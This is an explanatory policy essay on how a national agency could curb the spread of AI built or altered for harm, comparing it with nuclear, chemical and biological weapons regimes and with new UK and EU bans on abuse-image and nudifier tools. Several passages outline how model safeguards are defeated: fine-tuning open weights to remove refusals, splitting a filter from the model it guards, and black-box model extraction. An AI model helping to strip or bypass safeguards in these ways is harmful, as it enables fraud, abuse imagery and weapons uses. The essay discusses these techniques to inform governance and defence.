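# Government agencies to stop the spread of AI built for harm: what they would have to do

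## The proposal and the background it needs

An AI nonproliferation agency would be a government body whose job is to limit the spread of AI built or altered for harm. The term nonproliferation comes from weapons policy, where treaties, inspectorates, agreements among suppliers and national laws limit how many states and groups hold nuclear, chemical or biological arms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) raised many of the questions that such an agency would have to answer. Later proposals are more definite. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), a plan commissioned by the US government begins with export controls on the advanced AI supply chain. Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The government would use the time gained to build up its own expertise,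 then create a new regulatory agency, and only after that extend the regime to other countries.

Other public bodies do related work. A general AI regulator supervises companies that build or sell AI, and its rules may cover privacy or consumer safety as well as weapons. One design under discussion in Washington copies FINRA, the self-regulatory body that polices American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), examines that design. A police cyber unit investigates crimes, usually after someone has committed them. A testing institute measures what models can do but has no power to forbid anything. The United States has one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. ControlAI, an advocacy group,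 wants Congress to make CAISI an independent agency with regulatory powers.

The nonproliferation agency differs from the others in the people it would have to stop. A criminal group that alters a model to write malware will not apply for a licence, so the agency would have to work largely through others, such as the chip makers, cloud companies, developers and websites that supply what the group needs.

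Critics doubt that this can work or should be tried. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, called control through a global regulatory authority unwise and unlikely to succeed. It also thought bans and pauses on AI development futile, because many nations would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. It did accept that international accords can help against some malicious uses, so its objection applies more to a world authority than to a national agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it seeks to protect. A third worry is that industry would capture the agency, or that whoever holds power would politicise it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an AI security review agency founded in statute and replies that the government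 already acts on companies' unvalidated claims, behind closed doors. That is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that a new agency would do better, which Rasser treats as a design problem.

### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Developers find these weights through training. For a language model, they start with random weights, have the model guess the next word in a stretch of text, and adjust the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. They repeat this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

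A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. The result of a training run that costs many millions of dollars can therefore fit on a portable drive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its machines, and everyone else sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers and users can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to improve how well a model handles medical records, but the same technique can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

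Those refusals, which developers train into a model, are one of its safeguards. Developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs and check who holds an account. The developer of a closed model controls all three safeguards. Once the weights are public, there are no account checks, the filters are optional, and fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give a small example of how a filter can fail. Suppose a program, D, describes any picture in words, and its makers do not want strangers to use it to study people. They write a second program, A, which judges whether a picture is acceptable, and release a combined program that runs D only if A approves. Anyone who has the combined program may be able to take it apart and run D without the check. Critch and Russell looked to cryptography for a way to scramble a program so that it still works but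 nobody can separate its parts. They judged the known methods too inefficient for practical use.

### Four routes of proliferation

A dangerous model, or the ability to make one, can reach new holders by transfer, theft, copying or independent development.

Transfer is the simplest. A developer posts the weights on a public website, and strangers download them. Brundage and colleagues set out degrees of sharing, from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the method, to the trained model with its source code and tutorials. The more a developer shares, the less skill the next person needs. Sharing less lowers the risk of misuse but also slows honest research.

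Theft covers break-ins, spying and leaks by insiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy soon leaked onto the open internet.

An outsider can copy a closed model without access to its file. The outsider sends the model a long, systematic series of inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to work out its parameters or build a fair imitation of its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues listed this "black-box model extraction" among the plausible attacks of the following few years.

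Independent development means that another group builds its own equivalent, often from published science. Even in 2018, researchers were reproducing many new algorithms "in a matter of days or weeks", according to the same report. The forum essay *AI and cheap weapons* calls the likely result "Proliferation by Default". Few groups have nuclear or biological weapons, partly because they are expensive and technically hard to make, but the essay warns that the price of weapons-capable AI will fall.

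The countermeasures differ by route. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on open release, which address transfer, and stronger security for weights, which addresses theft. It also includes models that run only on particular hardware, so a stolen file is of little use without the machine. Giving access only to a limited set of users would make copying harder. None of these measures stops a group that can train its own model. For that case, the paper suggests that authorities prevent the training itself, which would require a far more intrusive power than guarding a file does.

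### The questions of 2018

The 2018 report grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a two-day workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage and Avin chaired the workshop, and 26 people signed the report, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. The report covers only deliberate harm, using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its stated aim was to identify topics for investigation, and it did not propose an agency. The parts most relevant here are in an appendix of research questions.

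One of these questions is what AI policy can learn from other dual-use fields, whose products serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Brundage and colleagues named chemicals, biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography. They thought AI most resembled cryptography, because AI and encryption both run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have a very wide range of legitimate applications, and can protect as well as harm. Governments might therefore default to the controls they had once put on encryption, including export rules under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier states. Brundage and colleagues warned that this "may well be a path we should avoid", or at least one to take very cautiously.

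They also raised the idea of central access licensing, in which users would reach a capability through secure data centres while the underlying code stayed with the provider. The provider could limit the speed of use, which would hamper large automated attacks, and could forbid misuse in its terms, which would give it clear grounds for legal action. Companies now offer closed models to the public in much this way. The drawbacks listed in the report still apply: outsiders can try to extract the model, well-meaning researchers can't see the technology's inner workings, and power becomes concentrated in a few organisations, which some workshop participants thought was the biggest threat from AI. The scheme also depends on a technological gap wide enough to keep people without access from building the same thing themselves, and the report left open whether the gap is that wide.

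Brundage and colleagues thought governments might be able to monitor computing hardware, as inspectors monitor fissile material and chemical plants. At the time, there was no major public effort to survey the world's computing resources. It was also unclear what to count, because video game consoles held a large share of total computing power but played little part in AI. Workshop participants discussed chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off them without first deleting the original, so that an authority could limit the number of copies. But secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none designed for AI.

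One question in the appendix is "How suitable would existing institutions be at playing this role", and another is how far the work would need new ones. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that the international bodies that deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are not ready to confront the risks that AI adds. That could be a reason to strengthen those bodies before founding another.

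Brundage and colleagues did not expect containment to succeed completely, because compliance would be imperfect and a determined, well-resourced actor could obtain code by espionage. They thought a combination of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable actors. That is a more sensible standard for an agency than keeping a model from every hostile state.

Rasser recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic took two of its most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days after the Commerce Department demanded an export licence for any foreign user. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three bills before it, one of them a discussion draft. The bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

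### Six tasks for an agency

A body with this remit would have six tasks, whatever its name and wherever it sat in government.

1. Define the target. The law has to state what the agency may act against, and the size of a model is a poor guide. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites research in which AI built for drug discovery could readily generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them on no regulatory watchlist. The paper recommends a detailed list of dangerous capabilities, which would apply to small specialised systems as well as to frontier models, the most capable of their time. A definition also has to deal with harmless products that someone converts, such as the delivery drone in Critch and Russell's paper that ends up carrying explosives.

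2. Learn from earlier regimes. Many proposals take as their pattern the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the objections to an "IAEA for AI", among them that AI develops faster than institutions respond and that private actors play a much larger part in it.

3. Control inputs. In AI policy, nonproliferation has so far mostly meant export controls on chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, though it could extend to models, algorithms and data. A milder measure is to make companies report what they have. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, suggested this to the US Senate in April 2023, with example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for a computing cluster and 100 billion parameters for a trained model.

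4. Find and test models. An agency has to learn that a harmful model exists before it can do anything about it, and then has to measure what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. Tests can demonstrate a danger. They cannot yet rule one out, since by the account in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* nobody can currently set an upper bound on what an AI system is able to do.

5. Stop the spread by law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open which legal tools could reduce the proliferation of dangerous capabilities, and how the public could keep the benefits of wide access. Some drafters have gone ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

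6. Cooperate abroad. A file that one country bans can sit on a server in another. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* revives the early nuclear-age idea of an international organisation that would restrict dangerous technology and fund safe uses of it, so that every member had something to gain from joining. In the summer of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, leading scientists called for a new international body to coordinate the containment of AI risks. Rival states might not accept limits from such a body, and R Street's case against bans rests on the expectation that many would not.

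## What counts as AI designed for harmful use

The agency needs a legal definition of "AI designed for harm" that is clear enough for a developer to know whether a model is banned, and for a court to check. This is hard to write because the harmful purpose can arise when someone builds a system, when someone alters it, or only when someone uses it.

Purpose-built harmful AI is a system whose makers intend it for harm from the start, such as a voice program that a fraud gang trains to imitate bank staff. A converted model is a general or benign model that someone has altered for harmful use, usually by fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. A dual-use model is an unaltered model that has lawful uses but could also give serious help to an attacker.

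A product and the model inside it can belong to different classes. Suppose a seller takes a general model, adds a hidden instruction to help with phishing, and rents the result to criminals. The weights are unchanged, so the model is still dual-use, but the product is purpose-built. An agency could shut down the service and leave the model alone, which matters if thousands of other people use that model lawfully.

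### Where the classes fall in Critch and Russell's taxonomy

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms from AI by who created the technology and what they expected of it. In Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, no unified group is accountable for the technology. In Type 2, a group is accountable but expected no major effect on society. In Type 3, the creators expected a large effect but no substantial risk. In Type 4, "willful indifference", they foresaw harm as a side effect and went ahead. The creators intend harm only in Type 5, criminal weaponization, and Type 6, state weaponization.

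Purpose-built criminal systems clearly belong in Type 5. Converted models do too, if whoever alters a model counts as one of its creators. Critch and Russell seem to take that view, since both of their examples of criminal weaponization are conversions: the delivery drone that carries explosives, and a therapy program whose goal someone changes so that it inflicts psychological trauma. Dual-use models belong to other types, because an attacker who misuses an unaltered model did not create it. The developer may not have expected the misuse (Type 2), or may have expected it and sold the model anyway (Type 4).

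State weaponization of AI is awkward for a national agency, because its own government may be doing it. Critch and Russell thought that technical barriers against criminals would also work against states with no strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they offered only ideas with little chance of success, such as AI that helps negotiate peace treaties.

### Four tests of harmfulness

A law could base its definition on the maker's intent. This fits the ordinary idea of guilt and leaves honest developers alone, but intent is hard to prove when the maker denies it. Journalists use the name "nudifiers" for websites that use AI to undress people in photographs. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that the sites' main show of legal compliance was a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. An intent test also misses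 indifferent developers who want only sales.

A court can judge a system by its main function without having to establish intent. It asks what the product mostly does and why anyone would buy it. This test works for a nudifier, whatever users must agree to before using it. It works badly for general models, which have no main function, and for security tools that do the same things as criminals' tools.

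Capability is the only one of the four tests that can cover a dangerous general model before anyone misuses it, but it also covers many useful tools. It is also expensive to apply, so governments have often used the computing power used in training as a stand-in. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) objected that developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, and that the thresholds in effect exempted the military uses of the time. It added that a small model built for one military task can outperform a general one at that task. These are good objections to using computing power as a stand-in. They have less force against a regulator that measures what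 a model can do, though measurement has its own problems.

The last test, actual use, is the most accurate, but it always comes late. It is suitable for punishing users but is a poor way to stop a model from spreading, because thousands of people may have the file by the time of the first proven crime.

### The general purpose criterion

Chlorine posed a similar problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms, because it purifies drinking water but also killed soldiers in the First World War. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the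 general purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists of chemicals, but they determine what states must declare and open to inspection, and do not limit the ban. Using chlorine as a weapon violates the treaty even though chlorine is on none of the lists, and so would using a compound that nobody has invented yet. AI law could also avoid tying its ban to a list, since a list of forbidden models would be out of date within weeks.

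The criterion is much harder to apply to a file of model weights than to chemicals. An inspector can compare a stock of chemicals with the purpose its owner declares, and a pesticide plant with fifty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and no customers would look suspicious. The inspector can't infer the purpose of software from its quantity, because one copy is enough for any purpose, or from its contents, because a hospital's copy is identical to a fraud gang's. Chemicals also have identifiable owners who control who receives them, whereas the developer of an open-weight model releases it to everyone at once and cannot know what each of them wants it for. Applied literally, the criterion would make the same file lawful on one laptop and a weapon on another, and an inspector could not tell which was which by examining the file.

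A test based on purpose is easier to apply to how an AI system was made. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to produce illegal pictures has to choose training examples, try out the results and perhaps advertise the product, and each step leaves evidence of purpose. Regulators can use that evidence to judge purpose-built and converted systems, much as they use quantities to judge chemicals. An unaltered dual-use model provides no such evidence, because the harmful purpose comes from the user.

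### Seven hard cases

In the drug-discovery case below, a pharmaceutical research company's system produced a list of designs for novel nerve agents in 2022, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The researchers were exploring how others might misuse such a tool. An attacker would still have to make the chemicals from those designs.

The targeting systems in the table include Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Khlaaf and colleagues report contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. None of these is a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf and colleagues warn that general-purpose models are also entering military use, as commercial laboratories work with armed forces to fine-tune them on military data.

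Each cell answers the question of whether the test would mark the system as harmful.

| Case | Maker's intent | Main function | Capability | Actual use | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold to criminals | Yes; the advertising shows it | Yes for the product, but no for a general model inside it | Often no; free public models may be stronger | Yes, after the first crime | Purpose-built system, sometimes with a converted model inside |
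| Image model tuned to produce child abuse material | Yes for the person who tuned it, no for the original developer | Yes | Yes, along with many general image models | Yes, after the harm | Converted |
| The 2022 drug-discovery model, turned to propose toxic molecules | No; the researchers were studying misuse | Yes once altered, no before | Yes | No; nobody made a weapon | Converted, though without hostile intent |
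| Penetration-testing model, which looks for ways into a client's computers | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes | Depends on the computer owner's permission | Dual-use |
| Biological design tool, which proposes proteins or genetic sequences | No | No | Yes, if it gives serious help with toxins or pathogens | Yes, perhaps far too late | Dual-use |
| Military targeting system | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure; computing thresholds miss small systems | Depends on the laws of war | Purpose-built, by or for a state |
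| Frontier model with strong hacking ability | No | No; it has no single function | Yes | Yes, one user at a time | Dual-use |

No single test gives a sensible answer in every row. A test based only on capability would count the penetration-testing model and the biological design tool as designed for harmful use, though both do valuable work, and it might miss the criminal chatbot because the chatbot is not very capable. A test based on intent gives the right answer for the chatbot and the image model but does not help with the frontier model, which could do far more damage than either.

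The penetration-testing model is the hardest case in the table. Only the computer owner's consent separates lawful use from criminal use, and that consent can't be determined by examining the software. Laws on hacking tools have run into the same problem.

The drug-discovery case shows why such laws need careful drafting. A ban on altering a model to design poisons, with no exception for research, would have criminalized the people who showed that the danger was real. A law based only on intent would have cleared them, but it would also have left the altered model uncontrolled, and the model would be just as useful to someone who stole it.

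### Laws that already ban AI by purpose

Lawmakers in Britain and the European Union have written bans of this kind, all for sexual images. Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is wide enough to cover a file of model weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

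A holder or supplier has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they held or supplied. A company that stores the material for a customer commits no offence if it did not know what it was storing and removes the material promptly once it finds out. The words "make or adapt" cover both purpose-built and converted systems. On a natural reading, they do not cover the developer of a general image model that a stranger later misuses.

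The Act became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 72, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, did not, and in late August the official online text still marked it as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply throughout the United Kingdom.

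A companion offence, in section 99 of the same Act, has been in force since 29 June. It bans making, adapting or supplying a tool for use in creating fake intimate images of a person. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use, so prosecutors need not prove what the maker intended. This is a better test than intent alone, because a disclaimer on a website would probably not persuade a reasonable person who had seen the rest of the site. A maker has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use on people who had not consented. The maximum sentence is three years, and possessing such a tool is not an offence.

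The EU's version reaches further into dual-use territory. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They cover systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and systems that do the same with realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the law by putting such a system on the market in either of two situations:

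- producing the material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who bypasses the safeguards of an otherwise lawful system to make the material breaks the law, but someone who produces it by accident does not.

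The second of the provider's situations depends on what the system can do. A developer may build a model that could produce forbidden images, but must guard against that use. The regulation's preamble states that the ban should not prevent the development of such technical capabilities. The phrase about significant technical modification protects a developer whose model becomes harmful only after someone else has substantially reworked it. Regulators will have to decide whether a few hours of cheap fine-tuning count as significant. If they do, the developer of an open-weight model faces little risk under this rule, and liability falls on whoever did the fine-tuning. The preamble also lets the duty to correct misuse vary with how a provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as its example. This concession is realistic because a provider cannot recall a model that others have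 downloaded.

The EU adopted the ban quickly. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and member governments added it in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

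Criminal penalties across the EU would come from a separate law, a revised directive on child sexual abuse that negotiators agreed on in June 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive on child* (2026) describes it as criminalising the design, adaptation, distribution and supply of AI systems for making abuse material. The university documentation centre CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal* gives the key words as "specifically designed or adapted", so whether the directive covers a system depends on the system's purpose, as with the British offence. When the agreement was reached, the directive still needed formal adoption by the Parliament and the Council (Digital Watch, *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse*).

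### The first days of the EU ban

Mantzarlis and Shultz could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites from Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The one site that seemed to have closed operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, said that an unenforced ban "is like a speed limit without speed cameras". Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

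One day is too short to judge a law, but the test does show what enforcement will involve. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban plainly covers these purpose-built sites, but closing them would leave the general-purpose model they run on available to the next operator.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had argued in October, in *Targeted and Ignored*, that the ban should also cover the misuse of open-weight models and what they call gateway sites, which are pages about a named person that link directly to a nudifier. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages, some with their official portraits. A gateway page contains no AI, so a ban on harmful systems may not cover it, even though many users reach the tool through such pages.

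### What an agency could prohibit, license or watch

An agency could prohibit purpose-built criminal systems outright, from making them to supplying them. A ban on possession makes sense only for tools with no lawful use, such as generators of child abuse images, and even then some people must be able to hold and test them. The British offence exempts the security services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people acting to prevent or investigate crime. The EU regulation's preamble mentions people who test whether a system complies with the ban. An AI nonproliferation agency would need a similar exemption for its own laboratories.

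Military systems are a separate case because governments regard much of the harm their makers intend as lawful, and the AI Act excludes systems built solely for military use. A national agency could license their export and watch for their spread to criminals or hostile states, but it could hardly forbid its own armed forces to use them. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that personal data in commercial models can feed surveillance and target lists, and that policymakers should also consider removing it from training data.

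The agency could ban converting models for harmful use and supplying the converted models, with permits for research like that of 2022. The original model would stay lawful, and its developer would be responsible only for misuse that was easy to foresee and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented, much as under the EU rule.

An outright ban is a poor fit for dual-use models because it would block their lawful uses too. For a closed model, an agency could attach licence conditions to the access the developer gives. For an open-weight model, the agency could set conditions before the developer publishes it, but afterwards could do little more than watch for services and altered versions that break the law.

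Critics could object that, under this division, the agency would ban the small offenders and license the dangerous systems. They would be right about the scale of the harm. A frontier model that can break into well-defended networks is more dangerous than any chatbot on a criminal forum, even though nobody designed it for crime. Four of the six types of large-scale harm in Critch and Russell's tree also come from creators who did not intend harm.

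Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that it is still enforceable. Prosecutors can prove purpose from advertisements and training data without measuring how capable a model is, and the ban puts almost no burden on honest developers. It also gives companies that supply the offenders a clear rule to act on. The nudifier sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and the Commission has already asked app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such tools off their services. These are good reasons to have the ban, but they don't give us reason to expect much protection against an attacker who uses a powerful general model as its developer released it.

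## How nonproliferation regimes work and which of their conditions AI meets

Proposals to keep powerful general models away from attackers mostly borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each type of weapon has its own nonproliferation regime, a set of treaties, supplier agreements and laws. The nuclear regime is the model for an "IAEA for AI". It is the best known and best funded of the three, but it may not be the closest match for AI.

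### The nuclear regime

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their arms but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspect their nuclear plants. In exchange, they keep the right to nuclear power.

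The inspections, which the agency calls safeguards, resemble a bank audit. A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant then keeps accounts, and about once a year its operator closes the books:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors check the entries by weighing containers, taking samples and measuring radiation. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Every measurement has some error, so the sum rarely comes to exactly zero, and the agency has to decide how large a gap matters. It compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least a fifth of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The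 agency also wants to detect a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to do this within one month.

This works well for an ordinary power reactor, where an inspector can count the fuel assemblies, but less well for a large plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to depend on cameras, seals and a near-constant presence.

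An audit also cannot detect nuclear material that a state never declared. To look for such material, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal secret enrichment. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden work, it draws what it calls a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU told the agency's board that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

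If inspectors find a breach, they report it to a board of 35 governments, 13 of which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Council decides on sanctions or military action, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five are the same states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

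All this takes a large organisation. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million and its total resources at €759 million, which also cover work on medicine, farming and reactor safety. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Funding is a weak point. The EU complained that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of their regular dues for 2025.

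### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. It reaches further into private industry than the NPT, which makes it relevant to AI. It has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, alongside the general purpose criterion. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any use outside weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, including an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

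Each member state sets up a national authority that collects declarations from companies and passes them on. This authority is the closest equivalent in any of these treaties to a national nonproliferation agency. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then visit the declared sites, with more frequent visits to sites that handle chemicals on the more dangerous schedules.

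A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can start on 12 hours' notice, the accused state cannot refuse it, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No state used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return. If a member does not fix a breach, the others can suspend its rights, recommend sanctions or take the matter to the Security Council. The OPCW has around 500 staff and has recently spent between €80 million and €90 million a year.

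The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to send in a yearly report on their high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks it. A small support unit in Geneva administers the treaty. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff, and a review conference in 2022 had agreed to add a fourth. The treaty's budget is roughly $2 million a year.

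Governments tried to add inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts began studying methods in 1991, and negotiators had a draft protocol ready by 2001, when the United States rejected it. US officials worried about the trade secrets of American drug companies. The US ambassador also argued that a weapons programme would need so little space that a cheat could hide it in "legitimately undeclared facilities". A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

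### Supplier groups and Resolution 1540

Treaties bind states that want or might want weapons, while supplier groups coordinate controls among the states that export the goods needed to make them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group, formed in 1985 in response to Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran, covers exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some software.

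These groups have no inspectors and no penalties. Their members agree on lists of goods, license their own exporters, and tell one another which licences they refuse, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another. The groups work by consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it, so they have had to coordinate new controls outside the group.

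Treaties and supplier groups deal poorly with private sellers and buyers. In the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network of businesses that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After the network was exposed, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in 2004, which binds every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others do so. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export. A committee with up to nine experts reviews states' reports, but a state that does little faces no automatic penalty.

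Of all these instruments, Resolution 1540 comes closest to the job of an AI nonproliferation agency, because it covers private groups and obliges governments to act through their own laws. The Arms Control Association wants states to affirm that it extends to AI that helps such groups build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its definition of controlled items already includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce these weapons, so a government that put a biological design model on its list could argue that the resolution applied. It would not cover AI for fraud, hacking or abuse images.

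### The record of compliance

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within the next decade or so. Nine have them today. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and credits the agency with helping to reverse most of the breaches it found. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, gives the agency less credit, suggesting that its greatest use may be as a framework within which states can give way to American pressure. Both may be right, since alliances, cost and technical difficulty also kept many states from trying to build weapons, and we can't observe what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

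By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of agent in total.

The failures are more instructive for anyone designing a new agency.

Iraq belonged to the NPT and passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Some of the work took place close to buildings that inspectors regularly visited, but they had authority to look only at declared material. The programme went on for several years, perhaps a decade, according to a history quoted by Marginal Revolution. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it, and the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol.

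**North Korea.** In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. After ten years of crises and deals, it expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts only Iraq and North Korea as having effectively expelled international inspectors.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while serving as one of its three depositary governments. Its Biopreparat programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people by Wasil and colleagues' count and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. The outside world learned the programme's extent from defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

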